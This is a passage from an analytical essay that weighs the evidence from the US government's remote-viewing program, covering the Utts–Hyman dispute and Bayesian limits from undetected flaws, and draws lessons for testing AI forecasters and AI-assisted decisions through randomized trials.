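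When the evidence has to stay private, the closest substitute for replication is a second team with the same access. That team should write down its estimate before seeing METR's. Two separate estimates near 2 would be much more convincing than one. Anthropic already works with two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture, so this would not require a new kind of arrangement.

Testing an AI forecaster usually takes much less access. An outsider can send questions to the system, record its answers and wait for the events, without knowing how the company trained it. The tester needs an assurance that the model version won't change during the test, a record of the pages and market prices the system saw, and the right to publish a bad result. To interpret the developer's earlier scores, the tester also needs a list of every test the developer ran, including unannounced ones. None of this would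 reveal how to build the system, so commercial secrecy is a weak reason for refusing these requests.

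## Testing whether the advice improves decisions

A forecaster can pass an independent accuracy test and still not help the people who consult it. AIR judged the usefulness of remote viewing mainly by interviewing recent users of the Fort Meade unit, three of the viewers and the program manager. AIR had no way to compare decisions made with the viewers' reports to decisions made without them.

### What the intelligence agencies said

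Agencies usually tried the unit after hearing from its manager. About half the groups the manager approached agreed to take part. They hoped for information they could not get otherwise, or not as quickly and cheaply. They asked what was at a certain place, where a person or object might be, or what someone's background was.

The users told Mumford and colleagues that the reports were vague. General features of a situation were often right, but concrete details were often wrong and sometimes contradicted key facts the agency already knew. The reports also contained much irrelevant material, and viewers working on the same question often disagreed. Even the most favorable group found the information inadequate for operational decisions. That group's manager said that many analysts would not use the reports unless ordered to. Most agencies were unwilling to pay for more sessions from their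 own operational budgets.

Users also rated 40 viewings from 1994 and 1995. On a scale from 1 (highly accurate) to 6, accuracy averaged 3.0, which meant that a report "possibly" contained something accurate. Value averaged 3.5 on a scale from 1 (major significance) to 5 (none). The three viewers scored almost the same. Two organizations gave much better ratings than the rest, but the viewers had known a good deal about those organizations' targets beforehand.

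The viewers admitted that they sometimes changed their written reports to fit known facts, even when they had "seen" something different. They said previous managers had done this too. When a report has been changed this way, its agreement with the known facts is not evidence that remote viewing works.

The American Institutes for Research advised against further use of remote viewing partly because no report had guided an intelligence operation. The advice was reasonable, but the interviews with users are weak support for it. Hyman wrote that asking users whether the information had been accurate and useful could reveal very little. Their answers would be too generous because of subjective validation, or too harsh because of contempt for psychics. An analyst might also ignore a good report for fear of ridicule, so the lack of operational use partly reflects the program's reputation. The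 disagreement between viewers is better evidence, because if three people put the same missing object in three different places, at least two are wrong regardless of what users thought of the subject.

### One crane, two verdicts

The Semipalatinsk session shows why a striking success may be of no use to an intelligence agency. In the session, Pat Price tried to view a site that American analysts called Unidentified Research and Development Facility-3. *Parapsychology in Intelligence* (Kress, 1977) describes the plan. Kress, a physicist who managed the project for the CIA, knew that Price produced bad information along with good. He compared Price to a noisy communication channel, which can still be useful if you know how noisy it is.

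Kress picked two features from photographs of the site, a tall crane and four structures that looked like oil derricks. If Price described both, Kress would start asking about things the CIA did not know. He would also keep testing Price on known features and use the error rate to judge how much to trust his other answers. This was a sensible plan, and better than anything AIR later found in the operational program.

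A nuclear analyst evaluated the session from its tapes, transcripts and sketches, day by day. *An Analysis of a Remote-Viewing Experiment of URDF-3* (Stillman, 1975) reports that the experimenters gave Price the coordinates, showed him maps and told him the target was a scientific military research and test area. On July 9, 1974, Price described low buildings partly dug into the ground, which fitted the site well, and mentioned a gantry crane for heavy lifting. He also described nine landmarks that did not exist there, including a 500-foot antenna, an outdoor pool and a three-story main building.

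That evening Puthoff phoned Price and asked him to draw the crane as exactly as possible. Price began the next day's discussion by saying he had realized how big the crane was when he saw a man walk past one of its wheels. His sketch closely resembled the real crane, which ran on rails. But he then described three gantry cranes where there was only one, along with a domed building and a silo that did not exist. On the third day the experimenters showed him a drawing of the actual site and asked whether four structures in it might be the top of one underground building. Price said there was nothing underground in that area, but the building actually went down about 50 feet.

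Price had already mentioned a crane that afternoon, so the phone call doesn't explain why he did. But it told him which of his many statements mattered. Ersby (2017), in *Pat Price's remote viewing of URDF-3, Semipalatinsk, USSR in 1974*, infers that someone who knew the site must have spoken to SRI before the call. Kress believed the experimenters knew nothing about the site, and his account doesn't mention the call. But on the second afternoon an experimenter phoned Price again and told him to look west of the main building for something as large or as unusual as the crane. The four derrick-like structures stood in roughly that direction, and Stillman thought the experimenter was obviously trying to get Price to see them. So by then somebody had probably told the experimenters what to look for.

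Price never reported the derricks. Kress and his branch chief were so impressed by the crane that they dropped the requirement and continued, which is the kind of change a fixed plan is meant to prevent. When Kress later asked about the derricks, Price said they were no longer there. New reconnaissance showed that two were partly dismantled but all four were still basically visible.

Stillman found Price's drawing of the crane hard to explain but still judged the session a failure, because a user with no way of checking the report could not have told fact from fiction. Utts objected that Stillman must have expected a successful viewing to contain only accurate information. That is unfair, since Stillman declined to mark Price down for missing landmarks. Kress was much more sympathetic to remote viewing but also decided that the good information was mixed with too much bad to be useful. It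 is therefore consistent to find the drawing hard to explain and still conclude that an intelligence officer could not have used the report as a whole.

### Cases the review left out

May objected that the CIA had decided the outcome before the evaluation began. He said the agency had kept positive findings out of the material, left important figures from the program's history off the interview list and ignored earlier Defense Department reviews. He was hardly neutral, since he had directed the research that lost its funding. But he was right that the scope was narrow, and Mumford and colleagues listed their focus on recent operations as a limitation. The narrow scope does not prove that anyone chose it to produce a negative answer.

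Some of the older cases impressed intelligence officers. In one test, the CIA gave Price photographs of the outside of two foreign embassies whose interiors its agents had already seen. Kress reports that Price correctly located the code room in both and got details such as the colors of marble stairs right, but that much else was vague or wrong. The operations officer saw "definite operational possibilities". Later Price described a guerrilla training site in Libya, and reconnaissance confirmed some of what he said. The Libya desk officer sent him more questions, but Price died a few days after receiving them.

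In *Star Gate*, May cites the kidnapping of the American general James Dozier in Italy in December 1981. The viewer Joe McMoneagle drew a circular park with a cathedral, and searchers matched the drawing to Padua, where Dozier was later rescued. May does not say the drawing led the rescuers there. Judging the drawing's value would require knowing what else the viewers reported about Dozier, how many other cities the drawing could have fitted, and whether the police changed their search because of it.

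AIR also drew on the laboratory research, pointing out that intelligence work lacked the limited set of targets and the feedback that viewers had in experiments. Smith, in *Addendum & Corrections*, complained that the research chosen for review had done little to develop better techniques for the operational unit. If Smith was right, neither supporters nor critics could learn much from that research about what the unit could achieve.

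Kress had suggested a more direct test in 1977. An agency could use remote viewing to aim its conventional methods, such as satellites or listening devices, and see whether they then collected more. Random assignment would have made this a real experiment. For each request, a coin toss could decide whether the analyst received the viewers' report or one written by an intelligent colleague with the same background information and no claim to psychic ability. The colleague's report is necessary because the viewers may have provided nothing beyond good ordinary analysis, as Mumford and colleagues suspected.

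### What a 20% accuracy rate is worth

May told the review panel that about 20% of the information a viewer supplied was accurate, but nobody could tell which 20% at the time of the session. Hyman reported this estimate and warned that using such information might make matters worse.

Suppose acting on a true statement gains 3 units of value and acting on a false one loses 1. The units could be days of work saved or wasted. At 20% accuracy, the average result of acting on a statement is

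0.2 × 3 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.2.

An agency that acts on everything therefore loses, even though each success is worth three times as much as each failure costs. Now suppose it acts only on statements known to be 60% reliable. The average becomes

0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 1 = 1.4.

A viewer can improve decisions by marking which statements are fairly certain, even if the statements are no more accurate overall. For example, a viewer might make 100 statements, of which 20 are true, and mark 20 as fairly certain. If 12 of the marked statements are true, the marked ones are 60% reliable and the other 80 are only 10% reliable. If acting on a true statement gains 3 units and acting on a false one loses 1, acting on all 100 loses 20 units, while acting only on the marked ones gains 28.

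Calibrated confidence makes partial accuracy useful, because each user can then apply a threshold that suits the decision. With these gains and losses, acting is worthwhile when a statement is more than 25% likely to be true. Someone who would lose 9 units by acting on a false statement should act only when the likelihood is above 75%.

Checks that take few resources can partly replace calibration. If checking a statement against a satellite photograph used up 0.3 units, the agency could check every statement and act only on the true ones, for an average gain of 0.2 × 3 − 0.3 = 0.3 per statement. Kress's proposal to use remote viewing to aim other methods relied on this. The approach fails when checks take too many resources or, as often happens in intelligence work, are impossible.

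Repetition can also help if the question has a fixed set of possible answers. May describes a study of whether psychics could find a missile hidden in one of ten shelters. He reports that they chose the right shelter more than two and a half times as often as expected by chance, and that a statistical method combined 452 choices, about 38 per trial, to find the missile in all 12 trials. If a quarter of the choices in a trial were right and the wrong ones were spread evenly, the correct shelter would receive nine or ten choices and each of the others about three. In the unit's usual work, three viewers each produced a few pages about an open-ended question, so their answers could not be combined this way.

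AI forecasters are much easier to test because they attach a probability to each answer, which testers can check against events. Testers can't check an AI briefing this way if it is written in confident prose without probabilities. The briefing's reader is in much the same position as the reader of Price's report, although far more of what they read is probably true.

### Trials of people with and without AI advice

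The direct way to test advice is to give it to a randomly chosen group and compare how well they decide with how well others decide without it. *AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024) did this with forecasting. It randomly assigned 991 people one of three AI assistants to use while answering forecasting questions. One was GPT-4 instructed to reason like a superforecaster, and another was the same model instructed to be overconfident and neglect base rates. The control group had an older, weaker model that did not help with the forecasts directly.

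Both GPT-4 assistants improved accuracy by 24% to 28% compared with the control group. In the planned analysis, the good advice was not clearly better than the deliberately poor advice. When the researchers left out one question with extreme results, the good assistant's advantage over the control group rose to 41%, while the poor one's was 29%. However, they made that comparison after seeing the data.

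Hyman similarly thought that a remote viewer with no psychic powers might still help an analyst, through common sense or by suggesting a new way to look at a problem, though he added that there were more efficient ways to get this benefit. The poor assistant may have helped in the same way, by making people think longer or consider something they had missed. But it was still GPT-4 and knew a lot about the world, so its estimates may simply have been better than most people's. To separate these explanations, a trial would need another group that received only prompts to reconsider, with no facts or estimates.

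Bad advice can also do clear harm. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases with advice from a language model. For half the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into the advice on three of the cases. Those doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic accuracy, compared with 84.9% for the other doctors. All of them had been trained to use AI and were free to ignore the advice. A specific wrong diagnosis seems more dangerous than a poorly reasoned forecast that is still roughly right.

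Good advice does not always improve doctors' decisions. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, 50 doctors diagnosed written cases with or without GPT-4. The median score was 76% with it and 74% without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it, so the doctors who had it made little use of the better answers available to them.

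The results were better for decisions about treatment. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 92 doctors to manage five cases with or without GPT-4. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2). They also spent about two minutes longer on each case, so extra thinking may explain part of the gain. The study could have measured how much by having a control group spend the same two minutes on a checklist.

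A larger trial found no benefit for members of the public. *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2025) describes how 1,298 people in Britain read descriptions of medical problems and had to say what might be wrong and what to do about it. Some used one of three language models, and the rest used whatever they would normally use at home. Given the full descriptions directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People who consulted the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time, no better than the control group.

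People left out important symptoms in the conversation, and the models often mentioned a correct condition among several wrong ones, so the user had to guess which to believe. May's viewers had left intelligence officers with the same problem. Today's models are much better than those in the trial and may ask for missing details more often. But a higher score on medical questions would not prove that they do, because the models in the trial already scored very high.

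All these trials used written cases or forecasting questions. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report results from real patients in the MASAI trial of breast cancer screening, which randomly assigned more than 105,000 Swedish women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each X-ray, as usual. In the other group, specialized software gave each X-ray a risk score and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read the low-risk X-rays and two read the high-risk ones.

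The AI-supported group had 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women diagnosed between screenings, compared with 1.76 in the control group. These are mostly cancers that screening missed or that grew quickly. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial was designed to show that screening with AI was no worse, and it did. Screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% without it, and gave no more false alarms. It also reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44%. The trial has not shown that fewer women die, which would take much longer.

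This is stronger evidence than the written cases, because it measures what happened to patients under the whole procedure. The procedure also made good use of partly accurate software, because the clinics used its risk score to decide where a second radiologist was most needed, much as the agency in the 100-statement example could use the marks to decide what to act on. A chatbot that lists four possible diseases in the same confident tone gives its user no such guidance.

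### Accurate forecasts that change no decision

May gives an example of perfectly accurate remote viewing that is useless. A viewer is asked to find a Soviet submarine off California. She describes its interior exactly, names the captain's children and reports what the crew had for dinner. When asked to look outside, she describes water. Every statement is true, but none of them helps the navy work out where to search.

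Probabilities that score well for accuracy can also fail to improve decisions. Suppose a backup supplier costs $20,000 and would prevent a $200,000 loss if the main supplier failed. The backup is worth buying when the chance of failure is above 10%. If the true chance is 14% and an AI forecaster's estimate is 8%, the company will skip the backup and be $8,000 worse off on average, although the error adds only 0.06² = 0.0036 to the expected Brier score. If the true chance is 70% and the estimate is 50%, the error adds 0.04, about eleven times as much, but the company loses no money because it would buy the backup at either probability.

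To test whether a forecast improves decisions, a tester should record what the user would have done without it, what they did with it, and the consequences of each choice. A forecaster with a slightly worse Brier score may improve decisions more if it is more accurate near the probabilities at which users would switch from one choice to another.

Conditional forecasts are harder to test because only one of the conditions occurs. For example, a company might get two forecasts of how likely a delivery is to be late, one if it sends an inspector and one if it doesn't. If it sends the inspector, there will be no outcome to check the second forecast against.

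Accurate conditional forecasts can still lead to the wrong decision. Suppose a quarter of a company's suppliers are in trouble. Without an inspector, troubled suppliers are late 50% of the time and the others 4%. Sending an inspector halves both risks. The company sends inspectors to 80% of the troubled suppliers but only 10% of the others. An AI given these figures, but not told which suppliers are in trouble, will correctly forecast a 19% chance of lateness if an inspector goes and 7% if not. A manager who reads this as advice will stop sending inspectors, although they halve the risk for every supplier.

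The forecasts are accurate because an inspector's visit is a sign of trouble, but they mislead a manager who wants to know what effect a visit would have. Giving the AI everything the company knows about each supplier helps, but some signs of trouble may not be recorded. A more reliable method is to choose some suppliers at random and toss a coin to decide which of them get an inspector. For those suppliers, the correct forecasts are about 8% with an inspector and 16% without, and the difference is the inspector's real effect.

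The coin also makes the scoring fair, because chance decides which half of the forecasts go unscored and the scored ones are therefore representative of the rest. The company can do this cheaply with routine inspections, but a government deciding whether to impose sanctions cannot. The government would have to rely on how well the system had predicted the effects of smaller decisions that someone was willing to randomize.

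## What a good score proves: Utts against Hyman

A good score needs an explanation even when the answers that earned it have no practical use. Utts attributed the SAIC scores to a psychic ability, while Hyman thought nobody yet knew what had produced them.

### Utts's case for an established ability

Utts compared a viewer to a baseball hitter. Even the best hitters can't hit on demand, but their averages become steady over a long season. She expected a weak psychic ability to behave the same way, so she looked for a steady average over many sessions.

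Utts first ruled out luck. Besides the SAIC results, she cited a 1988 analysis she had co-written of all 154 experiments done at SRI since 1973, which included 227 people and more than 26,000 trials. Chance alone would produce results that strong less than once in 10²⁰ attempts. She granted that some of the early work had methodological problems, so she did not rest her case on that number. But the later SRI experiments, which she considered free of those problems, had shown the same level of success.

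She also argued that the same people kept succeeding. Six selected viewers had an average effect size of 0.385 at SRI. Three of them were later in the SAIC experiments, where two scored 0.35 and 0.34. The third fell to 0.14, but over only 40 trials, which is too few to tell whether that viewer had really got worse.

The two successful viewers' effect sizes also had a correlation of 0.90 across experiments. Utts thought this needed investigating because it could reflect the nature of the experiments, a fluke or a subtle flaw. The same judge scored both viewers throughout, so a leak that affected some experiments more than others would also have moved their scores together.

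Utts argued mainly that other laboratories had found effects of similar size, mostly with the ganzfeld method. In a ganzfeld session, the receiver reclines with halved ping-pong balls over the eyes and white noise in the ears, while a sender elsewhere usually looks at a picture or video clip. The receiver then picks the target from four candidates, so the hit rate expected by chance is 25%. Utts compared these results with those from remote viewing. The SAIC session count below corrects her figure of 455.

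| Laboratory | Method | Sessions | Hit rate | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRI | Remote viewing | 770 | | 0.209 |
| SAIC | Remote viewing | 445 | | 0.230 |
| Psychophysical Research Laboratories, Princeton | Ganzfeld | 329 | 32% | 0.167 |
| University of Amsterdam | Ganzfeld | 124 | 37% | 0.261 |
| University of Edinburgh | Ganzfeld | 97 | 33% | 0.177 |
| Institute for Parapsychology, North Carolina | Ganzfeld | 100 | 33% | 0.177 |

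The six programs' averages are closer together than chance would usually leave them, even if all six had measured exactly the same effect. The last three laboratories together had 111 hits in 321 sessions, about 31 more than expected by chance. Chance alone would produce a result that good less than once in 10,000 tries.

Utts argued that no flaw could easily explain this pattern. The experiments differed so much that each type would need its own flaw, and these flaws would all have to inflate scores by about the same amount. Fraud would require many experimenters, or even more participants, to cheat to a similar degree. She therefore considered the ability established.

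### Hyman's case for an unexplained result

Hyman conceded that he had no ready explanation for the scores, and he wrote that the case for psychic functioning "seems better than it ever has been". But he objected to inferring an ability from an unexplained score. Parapsychologists say the ability is present when a score beats chance and they have ruled out every ordinary cause, so their conclusion depends on nobody having overlooked one.

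Researchers had overlooked causes before. The founders of the Society for Psychical Research, set up in London in 1882, thought that only telepathy could explain the experiments with two men, Smith and Blackburn. Blackburn later confessed that the pair had tricked them and described how. Hyman listed other experiments, including Rhine's card guessing, that one generation had called conclusive and the next had dropped. He thought the SAIC experiments might be dropped too once outsiders had tried the procedure.

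A statistical error in the early SRI work went uncorrected for three years. A judge who matches two transcripts to two sites will almost always assign each transcript to a different site, and so will get either both right or both wrong. The chance of getting both right by luck is therefore one in two, but a test that treats the matches as independent puts it at one in four. *Paranormal Phenomena*, a chapter of the National Research Council's 1988 report, recounts that Puthoff and Targ made this mistake in 1976. Five of their first six experiments appeared significant, but only two remained so after J. E. Kennedy corrected the calculation in 1979.

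Hyman also denied that similar averages show a common cause. An effect size measures only how far a result lies from chance, not what caused it. A school where pupils copy from each other and a school with a generous examiner could have the same average grade. The averages also depend on arbitrary choices. In the early ganzfeld average, one experimenter supplied almost half the trials and another had only negative effects, so giving each experimenter equal weight would have changed the result.

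The SAIC experiments illustrate his point. Their average of 0.23 is close to the other laboratories' averages, but the individual experiments ranged from −0.07 to 0.55. If all six had measured the same fixed effect, chance would produce a spread that wide less than once in 100 times. Utts could reply that viewers, like baseball hitters, do better under some conditions than others. That is reasonable, but it would mean that the laboratories' averages match closely partly by accident, because they depend on which experiments each laboratory happened to run.

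Finally, Hyman wanted a positive theory, one that predicts when the ability should and should not appear. He contrasted psychic research with the discovery of Neptune. In the nineteenth century, Uranus strayed from its predicted path. Urbain Le Verrier rechecked the old observations, corrected errors in the calculations, and found that a smaller but precise discrepancy remained. He worked out where an unseen planet would have to be to cause it, and another astronomer found Neptune close to that spot. Parapsychologists could say only that scores were higher than chance, by amounts that varied between people and experiments.

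SAIC had the beginnings of such a theory. May's team suspected that a psychic sense, like sight and hearing, responds to change, and predicted better results for pictures whose colors varied more from one part to another. They found this correlation in Experiment 1 and Experiment 10. Utts cited a simulation as evidence that the complexity of the pictures did not explain it. Hyman called the finding preliminary, since parapsychologists had announced other such correlations that later failed. He was right to be cautious about two experiments from one laboratory, but this was the kind of evidence he had asked for.

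### The ganzfeld as a replication

Utts needed the ganzfeld experiments because no other laboratory had repeated SAIC's, but the early ganzfeld experiments had many flaws. Hyman reviewed 42 of them in 1985, and the National Academies summarized his findings. In 39 experiments, the researchers had run multiple analyses, which raises the chance of a false positive. Only 11 reports clearly described adequate randomization. In 23 experiments, the receiver judged the same picture that the sender had handled, and 12 reports contained statistical errors.

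Honorton disputed some of these flaws and argued that the rest were too minor to explain the results. He had support from two Harvard psychologists, whom the National Research Council had commissioned to review five areas of research. They concluded that the ganzfeld research used the most rigorous methods of the five. In their review, reprinted as *Parapsychology* (Harris and Rosenthal, 2024), they also found the combined result too strong to attribute to chance. According to the reprint's abstract, they refused to withdraw this favorable assessment under pressure. Hyman later accepted that chance was not the explanation, so their finding about chance did not settle the dispute over flaws.

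The Princeton results in Utts's table came from an automated version, the autoganzfeld, which Honorton and his colleagues ran from 1983 to 1989. Hyman doubted that these results confirmed the earlier ones, because most of the early experiments had used still pictures and succeeded, while in the autoganzfeld only video clips worked and still pictures gave an effect size of zero. SAIC's Experiment 1 had the opposite result, succeeding with photographs but not with clips. May's team suggested that the clips had covered too wide a range of subjects, and in Experiment 10 a narrower set did as well as the photographs. Hyman noted that the successful autoganzfeld clips had apparently covered as wide a range as the clips that failed in Experiment 1.

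This inconsistency is weaker evidence than Hyman implied. The gap between photographs and clips in Experiment 1 could have been due to chance, in which case there was no reversal to explain. In *Response to Hyman*, Bem (1994) answered that he and Honorton had made only modest claims of consistency, and that Hyman was wrong to call the two sets of results inconsistent. Bem also presented new analyses to address Hyman's concern that the experimenters had not randomized the targets properly.

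Later ganzfeld experiments did not settle the dispute. In 1999 Julie Milton and Richard Wiseman combined 30 newer studies and found an average effect close to zero. Two years later, Bem and two colleagues added ten more and reported that experiments following the standard procedure did find an effect. They proposed that departures from the procedure had lowered the average only after the 1999 result was known, so the explanation needed testing on new experiments. But the 1999 result already undermined Utts's claim of a robust effect that any competent laboratory could expect to find.

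### Utts's reply

Utts answered Hyman four days after he submitted his report. In her *Response to Ray Hyman's Report*, she denied that parapsychologists discard their old data and start again. Honorton, for example, had tried the ganzfeld because earlier experiments with dreams seemed to work, and he had automated it in response to criticism. She also cited an estimate that all the money and labor spent on parapsychology since 1882 would pay for less than two months of conventional psychology in the United States. The field's slow progress over a century is therefore less damning than it sounds.

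Hyman had complained that parapsychology was the only science whose central phenomenon appears solely as a departure from chance. Utts replied that scientists often establish an effect before they can explain it. Her example was a draft report that linked electromagnetic fields to cancer, although biologists had found no convincing mechanism. It turned out to be a poor choice, because in 1996 a National Research Council committee concluded that the evidence did not show such fields in homes to be a health hazard.

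Utts is right that an effect can be established before anyone can explain it. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain. But Hyman was asking for less than an explanation. He wanted parapsychologists to specify conditions under which their effect would reliably appear and to show what made it larger or smaller. Nobody knew how memory worked in the 1880s, when the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus plotted how quickly he forgot lists of syllables, yet other people could repeat the experiment and get a similar curve.

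Hyman had also written that no experiment in the field was reliable enough to assign to students. Utts proposed the autoganzfeld, but said that students would need several hundred sessions to be fairly sure of success. The trial that linked aspirin to fewer heart attacks also needed a large sample. It had 22,000 men, and a tenth as many would not have given a significant result.

Utts's estimate is about right. If the true hit rate is 33%, a student would need about 190 sessions for an 80% chance of a significant result, and would get one only about half the time with 100 sessions. But a class of twenty could run 200 sessions if each student ran ten. If several classes did this under a fixed plan and most got significant results, they would provide the classroom experiment Hyman asked for.

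Utts (1999) argued that some scientists misunderstand what statistics are for and had dismissed anomalous results on that basis. She also wrote that statistical results can suggest a cause but cannot conclusively verify one, a position closer to Hyman's than her 1995 conclusion was.

### The official reviews

Two earlier government reviews had examined the SRI work. In *Summary and Critical Evaluation of Research in Remote Viewing*, a secret report for an intelligence sponsor, Snyder and Snyder (1979) assessed only the methods and deliberately left open whether remote viewing was real.

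The SRI team had estimated that 66% of one viewer's statements about two sites in New York were accurate, compared with 37% when they checked the statements against other places. Snyder and Snyder took the transcript for one of the sites, Washington Square, and scored it against Yankee Stadium. The stadium scored 69%, while the real target had scored 68%. They had chosen Yankee Stadium because the viewer had mentioned a stadium, so it wasn't a random choice from all possible sites. But the result shows that a rating of nearly 70% isn't enough to identify the target.

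Snyder and Snyder also reported an analysis by the sponsor that illustrates a problem Hyman would later raise about statistical models. SRI had tested people on a machine that was supposed to pick one of four colors at random. Each color came up about equally often, but red and green followed each other more often than other pairs did. Someone who guessed red after green could beat chance without any psychic ability. The advantage was small, perhaps 27% correct instead of 25%, but over thousands of guesses it would be statistically significant. Snyder and Snyder had no evidence that anyone had used this strategy, and it is too weak to explain the best scores, such as one viewer's 167 hits in 500 tries.

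Puthoff claimed that SRI recorded every experiment in a master log and included it in the statistics. Snyder and Snyder objected that many experiments never appeared in any report, even in summary. They applied the same standards to failures. When three students at the University of California, Santa Barbara, tried a version of the SRI procedure and found no effect, Snyder and Snyder judged the experiment too badly designed to count against remote viewing.

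The 1988 review was much harsher. The National Academies committee called the case for remote viewing "not just very weak, but virtually nonexistent". It started from a survey of 28 published attempts, of which 15 had succeeded. Of the 13 that had gone through peer review, nine had succeeded, seven of them from SRI. In eight of those nine, the viewer or the experimenter knew the earlier targets, which could have left clues for the judge. In the ninth, a person who had visited the targets translated the viewer's descriptions for the judges. A later experiment avoided these faults but gave only a borderline result.

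According to the *Reply to the National Research Council Study on Parapsychology*, the committee's chairman said at the press conference that the committee's conclusions on parapsychology were perhaps its strongest. The report had found "no scientific justification" in 130 years of research for believing in parapsychological phenomena. In an earlier article on replication, Utts objected that Hyman had chaired the subcommittee after publishing a similar conclusion, and that no parapsychologist had helped write the chapter. She, Honorton and Palmer accused the committee of bias. Senator Pell then asked Congress's Office of Technology Assessment for a more balanced inquiry, which led to a one-day workshop in September 1988.

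The complaint about the committee's membership was fair, but it does not make the nine experiments credible, since anyone can check whether a translator knew the targets. The committee's sweeping statement about 130 years of research is harder to defend, because the committee had examined only a few research programs closely, and reviewers it commissioned had been favorable to one of them.

In 1995 the CIA approached the National Research Council before hiring AIR. In its *Letter from NRC* (1995), the council thanked the agency for considering it and referred back to the 1988 report.

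The American Institutes for Research (AIR) reached a milder verdict, accepting that hits had occurred more often than chance would predict. It found the cause unclear, because SAIC had used the same viewers, judge and photographs throughout, and nobody could separate their influences. It also found no clear evidence of a paranormal cause. AIR therefore concluded that the experiments could not distinguish an ability from a flaw, without claiming that remote viewing is impossible or that a flaw had produced the scores.

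### How an undetected flaw limits the odds

Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a belief in response to evidence, makes this dispute more precise. It works with odds. Odds of 1 to 1,000 mean that a claim is a thousand times as likely to be false as true. The rule is

new odds = old odds × (chance of the result if the ability is real / chance of the result if it is not).

If the ability is not real, a strong result can still come from luck or from a flaw that nobody has noticed. Let f be the chance that the experiment has an undetected flaw that would produce the result, and p the p-value. Then

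chance of the result without the ability = f + (1 − f) × p.

If f is 5%, and we generously assume that a real ability would always produce the result, the evidence multiplies the odds by at most the following amounts.

| p-value | If no flaw is possible | If a flaw has a 5% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 20 | 10.3 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 19.6 |
| 0.000001 | 1,000,000 | 20.0 |

If the chance f that a flaw would produce a good score without the ability is 5%, the score can favor the ability by at most 1/f, or 20 to 1. Lowering the p-value from one in a thousand to one in a million hardly matters, because at one in a thousand a flaw is already a much more likely explanation than luck. The SAIC experiments together have a p-value of about one in two million, and SRI's p-value of one in 10²⁰ adds nothing further.

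A reader's conclusion should depend on their starting odds. Someone who thinks that psychic ability conflicts with well-tested physics might start at 1 to 1,000. The evidence raises those odds to about 1 to 50, or a 2% chance that the ability is real. Someone who starts at even odds reaches 20 to 1, or about 95%. Utts and Hyman could therefore both be reasoning correctly from the same numbers. Utts saw no reason to treat this field differently from any other, which in effect means starting with odds that are not very low.

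The 5% is only an illustration, and the field's record suggests a higher figure. The National Academies cite a 1984 survey in which Charles Akers, a former parapsychologist, examined 54 experiments with significant results. He counted a flaw only if it could have been enough to produce the result, and found at least one in 46 of the experiments. The share would be lower among all experiments, because flaws create significant results, and SAIC's methods were also better than most. But even if the chance of a flaw were only 50%, the evidence could at most double the odds, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 500.

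The calculation also partly supports Utts's main argument. If three laboratories each have a separate 5% chance of a flaw, the chance that all three have one is 0.05³, or one in 8,000. Three successes could then multiply the odds by up to 8,000, from 1 to 1,000 to 8 to 1 in favor. But this holds only if the flaws are unrelated. If there is also a 1% chance of a flaw that all three share, such as a field-wide habit of not publishing failures, the limit drops from 8,000 to about 99, and the final odds are about 1 to 10. So it matters much more whether the laboratories could share a flaw than how many sessions they ran.

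A sceptic can misuse this reasoning by raising f whenever a result is unwelcome. Hyman came close to this when he wrote that no experiment can ever be shown to be free of flaws. That objection applies to every experiment in science, so it can't explain why this one should fail. His historical argument is better because it gives a reason to expect flaws here in particular. A fair sceptic would set f before seeing the results and lower it as outsiders search for flaws and find none.

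A positive theory can lift the limit in a different way, by making a precise prediction that comes true. In the formula, such a result is much less likely under any flaw. Errors in the old observations of Uranus, for example, might have produced a false discrepancy, but they would hardly have led an astronomer to a real planet. A score that is merely above chance is weaker evidence, since almost any leak would raise it too.

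### Remote viewing studies after 1995

In 2023 Patrizio Tressoldi and Debra Katz published a meta-analysis that statistically combined 40 effect sizes from 36 remote viewing studies, covering 1974 to 2022. After excluding extreme results, they found an average effect of 0.34, with a 95% range from 0.22 to 0.45, and no sign that unpublished failures had distorted it.

That is higher than SAIC's average and makes luck a very poor explanation, but it answers few of Hyman's other objections. The period goes back to the early SRI experiments, and combining studies does not remove any flaws they have. Tests for missing studies look for gaps in the pattern of published results, so they can't detect a leak or a biased judge. An average of 0.34 across different viewers, targets and judging methods is also the kind of mixed figure that Hyman thought meaningless. A large new experiment with a published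 plan would be more informative than another average, as it was for Bem's work on precognition.

Álex Escolà-Gascón and colleagues did collect new data in a study also published in 2023, which they presented as a follow-up to the CIA's experiments. They tested 634 people in two groups. The 347 who did not believe in psychic experiences received the coordinates of places and scored no better than chance. The 287 believers worked with images of places and scored significantly above chance. Believers who did better on a test of emotional intelligence tended to get more hits.

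The two groups differed in both their beliefs and their targets, so the comparison can't show which of these mattered, or whether something about the image task let people score well by ordinary means. Giving both kinds of target to both groups would have separated these possibilities. The link with emotional intelligence is more interesting because other researchers can test it. Many correlations in this field have disappeared, but if this one held up in a preregistered experiment at an independent laboratory, it would begin to meet Hyman's demand for lawful relationships.

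### The same limit on claims about AI

An AI forecaster needs no new physics, so its starting odds are much better than remote viewing's. Suppose a buyer thinks the odds are 9 to 1 that a new system forecasts better than someone who always answers 50%. The system then scores well on a careless backtest, which had a 30% chance of containing a flaw big enough to produce that score. The result multiplies the odds by at most 1/0.3, or about 3.3, but because the claim was already plausible, that can raise them to 30 to 1.

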